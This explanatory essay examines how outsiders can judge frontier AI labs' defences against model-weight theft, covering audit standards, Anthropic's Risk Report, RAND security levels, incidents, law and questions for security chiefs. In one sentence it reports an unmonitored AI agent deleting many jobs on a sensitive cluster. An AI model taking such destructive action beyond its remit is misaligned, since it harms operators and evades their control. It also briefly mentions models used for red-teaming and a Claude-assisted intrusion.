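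AI makes it practical to run far more trials. OpenAI is moving towards having its models attack its research systems continuously, because a change that looks harmless can undo a protection that worked the day before. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its test environments since it developed Mythos Preview. Models can find technical flaws at any hour, but a lab still has to rehearse with people to find out whether someone will act on an alert.

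## Judging whether a lab is secure

Labs usually keep the results of their attack exercises private. A customer deciding whether to send a lab medical records sees a policy, some certificates and whatever has appeared in the press. A regulator or board member can ask for more, but still depends on the lab's staff for answers. Each of them has to consider how different the evidence would look if the lab's security were bad, because a certificate that a badly protected lab could also get is very weak evidence of good security.

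### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Large customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses the supplier's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

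The lab chooses which systems the audit report covers, so it could submit the service that answers customers and leave out the research clusters that hold its checkpoints. Auditors also test many controls by sampling. Suppose employees copied weights 2,000 times in a year and skipped the required approval from a second person 20 times. An auditor who checked 25 of the 2,000 copies at random would have a 78% chance of finding nothing wrong, even though a single unapproved copy might be enough for a thief to steal the weights.

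ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certified company lists its risks, decides what to do about each and checks its own work, and an outside auditor confirms every year that this process is running. The standard lists 93 controls, but the company can leave out any it judges unnecessary, and it can accept a risk if the responsible manager agrees. A lab could therefore record that a foreign state might steal its weights, accept that risk and keep its certificate.

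Neither scheme specifies an attacker that the company must be able to stop, or requires a limit on outbound data low enough to protect a weights file. They are more useful to a hospital worried about patient records, because they cover the routine failures that expose customer data. The hospital should still check which systems the audit covered and, in a SOC 2 report, which controls the auditor found were not working.

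In 2024 Anthropic planned to manage risk in line with ISO 27001, and the same plan included measures aimed much more directly at theft, such as planting fake model weights to catch intruders (Anthropic, 2026). Someone worried about weight theft would learn more by asking about the fake weights than about the ISO standard.

### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

A company's statements about its own security are most believable when they are unflattering. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, with an appendix on protecting weights. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that the protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that use new chains of zero-days. The company says no frontier developer, itself included, can reliably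 stop these attackers yet.

Anthropic's admission about its own security is strong evidence because it could worry customers and investors. Its claim about other labs is weaker evidence, since Anthropic can't inspect their systems and the comparison makes its own security gap look normal.

The gap also affects Anthropic's best model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was making heavy internal use of an unreleased system it called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3". In May 2025 Anthropic had said that standard protected against non-state attackers, so its security was still designed to stop the same attackers even though its models had become far more capable.

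Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because it keeps adding computing from providers whose security varies, and its models improve faster than its defences. It also argues that closing off other ways to copy a model's capabilities, such as cheap distillation, gives competitors more reason to steal the model.

The report lists ten controls. Several are familiar, such as egress limits and two-party approval. Others include running only approved programs and making people with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. Six of the ten come with caveats, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and didn't identify which six controls they apply to, so a reader can't rely fully on any of the ten.

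A developer can also change what a standard covers without changing its name. ASL-3 originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, 2025, the same month it put the standard into effect, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It logged the change publicly and called it minor, but a customer who knew only that Anthropic protected Claude "at ASL-3" would have missed it.

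### The December 2026 reviews

The Financial Times reported on December 4, citing two unnamed people, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered the agency's questions.

Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the National Security Council and has looked into both companies' defences, told the Financial Times that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She said stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, which could slow model development.

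Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, saw a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on security. She said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This objection is reasonable because an outsider can't check whether an egress limit works or who approved the last copy of the weights. But a reviewer without access can miss weaknesses as easily as strengths, so actual security could also be worse than the assessments suggest.

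Anthropic's own documents support the reviewers on one point. RAND meant SL3 to stop insiders, including an employee who already has some access to the weights, but ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. Unless Anthropic does more than its standard requires, it falls short of SL3 in at least that respect. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written before the newspaper's report, was only slightly more favorable, judging security at frontier labs to be broadly equivalent to SL3.

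A lab described as "just below SL3" may be less secure than it sounds. RAND's framework for that level has 262 controls. A lab could have 261 of them and lack only the requirement that a second person approve copying the weights, in which case one bribed engineer could still take the model.

A board member should therefore treat protection against criminals as uncertain and assume there is no protection against capable states. The second conclusion is firmer for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic has said that it lacks this protection.

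### Tests by outsiders

A simulated attack gives more direct evidence of a lab's security than a policy does, but its value depends on what the testers were allowed to try. In 2024, Anthropic planned to have outside experts simulate a malicious employee and a compromised software supplier, and to have people try to get into its buildings. A lab that lets testers probe only its public website learns much less, though it can also truthfully say that outsiders test its security.

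Companies also pay outsiders to report security flaws. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes the break-in at OpenAI as part of such a programme. The break-in is strong evidence of a flaw, because the three Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's internal code. A year without such reports would be weaker evidence of good security, because someone who found a route to the weights could probably sell it for far more than the $6,500 OpenAI paid for this report.

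A model can refuse every dangerous request even if its weights are stored on a badly protected server, so testing a model is different from testing its developer's security, though the two are easy to confuse. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to their models, classifiers and training data, but the researchers were testing how well the models resist misuse.

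### Reading a lab's incident history

Judging labs by their number of known incidents favors companies that don't disclose them. Mowshowitz thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading the August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to admit them all. He added that his view assumed Anthropic hadn't left out the worst mistakes.

It is more useful to ask who noticed each incident and how long it had lasted. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. It shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about this. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company learned of it from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. No weights were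 taken. (This may be the same episode as the Discord group's access, though the descriptions of how people got in differ.)

In the failure behind that headline, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for the roughly 50,000 contractors who rate Claude's answers. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so an empty log at the time could have meant either that nobody was misusing the model or that the filters were off. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

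Nobody has publicly shown a theft of frontier weights from OpenAI or Anthropic, but how reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. If *p* is the initial estimate of the chance that a theft has happened, and *d* is the chance that a theft would become public, then the chance that one has happened, given that none has become public, is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). Suppose *p* is 20%. If only one theft in ten becomes public, the absence of a public case lowers the estimate to about 18%. If nine in ten do, the estimate falls to about 2%.

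These inputs are invented, but many of RAND's interviewees said that most top-level state attacks stay secret, so a lack of public reports should barely change an estimate of how likely such a theft is. It is better evidence that criminals haven't stolen a model, since they might try to sell it or demand money for it.

Anthropic's three testing incidents show that detecting a security failure depends largely on looking for one. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," said Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department AI official, in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*.

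Damage is easier to notice than copying. In another case from the Risk Report, an unmonitored AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, a sign that someone who only copied files would not have left.

### Why a level is hard to certify

Labs have good reasons to keep some details of their defences secret. A thief who knew the egress limit could stay just below it. Anthropic's public Risk Report omits certain weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring so that they don't end up in search engines or in AI training data, where a future model might learn them. But a lab with poor security would want to redact the same details, so an outsider can't tell from the redactions whether a lab is secure.

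An independent reviewer can read the full version and publish a conclusion without revealing the details. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. That is better than letting managers choose who reviews their work. The trust had not requested a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time.

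Even a reviewer with full access would struggle to certify that a lab meets one of RAND's security levels, because RAND defines each level by the attackers it stops. A reviewer can check whether a lab has the controls on RAND's list, but RAND regards the list as a minimum. No auditor can test SL4 directly, because that would take something like a hundred people working for a year, with the ability to bribe staff and intercept communications.

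The result also goes out of date. A lab that passes in March may open a new cluster in April and hire a thousand people by autumn. A certificate would be much more useful than a bare "SL3 certified" if it gave the date, the buildings and systems the reviewers examined, the models whose weights were there, and anything the lab refused to show them.

### What the law requires

American state laws mostly require a lab to write a security plan and follow it. Under California's SB 53, the largest frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. They can redact details for security reasons but must justify the redactions. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from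 January 2027.

California sets no minimum level of protection and doesn't require an outside security audit, so a lab that promises little will find the law easier to obey than one that promises a lot. General law may cover some of what California's law leaves out. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg that a mainstream cybersecurity company that made mistakes like Anthropic's could face lawsuits and possibly action by regulators.

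The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Companies that sign the code of practice must also state which attackers they intend to stop, including outside groups and insiders, and then adopt the code's security measures or others that achieve the same aims. A model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one, which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

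Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, including the parts of a security plan that the public never sees, and it can evaluate a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company can produce a good-looking plan quite easily. METR (2025) has published an example framework, based mainly on the European code, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. This helps a company writing its first framework, but the regulator still has to find out whether the company follows what it has written.

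### Help and pressure from governments

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It finds that a scheme works less well when any of four parts is weak: the body in charge, the security requirements, the checks on compliance, or the means of enforcement. California's law has penalties, but each company writes most of its own requirements and nobody has to inspect the result.

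Mitch and colleagues then sketched four approaches for AI developers.

| Approach | How someone would check | What happens to a lab that fails | RAND's rating of the security achieved | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law enforced by a new government institute | Audits, inspections, government attack exercises | Penalties, or an order to suspend operations | High | Heavy |
| Condition for selling to the federal government | Outside audits, regular scans for flaws | Loss of permission to sell | Medium | Moderate |
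| Certification run by the industry | Outside audits, regular scans for flaws | Loss of the certificate, public notice | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | No formal checks | Nothing | Low | Light |

These ratings are judgements about schemes that don't exist yet. Only the first scheme would apply to every developer of high-risk models and set goals for stopping attacks by states. It would also cost the most, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could hold back innovation and shut out small companies. The choice between the four depends largely on how dangerous someone thinks the models are. A person who expects catastrophic harm has good reason to prefer the first, while someone less worried may think an industry certificate is enough.

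Neuberger's call to require more of the labs fits the first approach best. Rosen argued that the companies also need more government support, including classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. A government could provide both kinds of help under any of the four approaches. Mitch and colleagues also suggest giving developers more access to government programmes for attack exercises and staff vetting.

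Classified information could help a CISO a great deal. If an intelligence agency knows that a foreign service has compromised a particular supplier, a warning would let the lab stop using that supplier before anything goes wrong. But the agency may hesitate to warn the lab, because the lab's response could reveal the agency's source. The CISO might also have to ask engineers without security clearance to replace a working system without telling them why.

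A government team could imitate an attack by a foreign state better than a hired security firm can, and an agency can check a job applicant against records that no company sees. But an agency that tests a lab's defences also learns how to get through them, so someone who worries about a government taking the weights for itself will want limits on who keeps the test results.

### Questions for a CISO

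A CISO may reasonably refuse to give an ordinary customer the figures in these answers, but a board member, or a regulator who can keep the figures confidential, should insist on seeing them.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
| --- | --- |
| Which attackers should each of our models be safe from, and which have we decided not to stop? | A named grade of attacker for each model, including unreleased ones; who accepted the remaining risk, and when they will look at it again |
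| How many copies of our best model exist, and how many people can make another? | Two numbers and the date someone last checked them; checkpoints, compressed versions and copies at partners' sites all count |
| How long would a thief need to get the weights out, and how soon would we notice? | A time for a compressed file leaving through every exit at once, and a detection time from a recent exercise |
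| Who last tried to steal a model in a test, and what could they not try? | The testers' names, how far they got, the limits on them, and the flaws that are still open |
| Which important control was broken for longest last year? | A specific case, how long it lasted and who found it; "none" probably means that nobody looked |
| When did security last delay a release or stop a training run? | A date and the cost; also the last time someone overruled the security team, and why |
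| Which outsiders have checked these answers? | Who chose them, what access they had, and what the company refused to show them |
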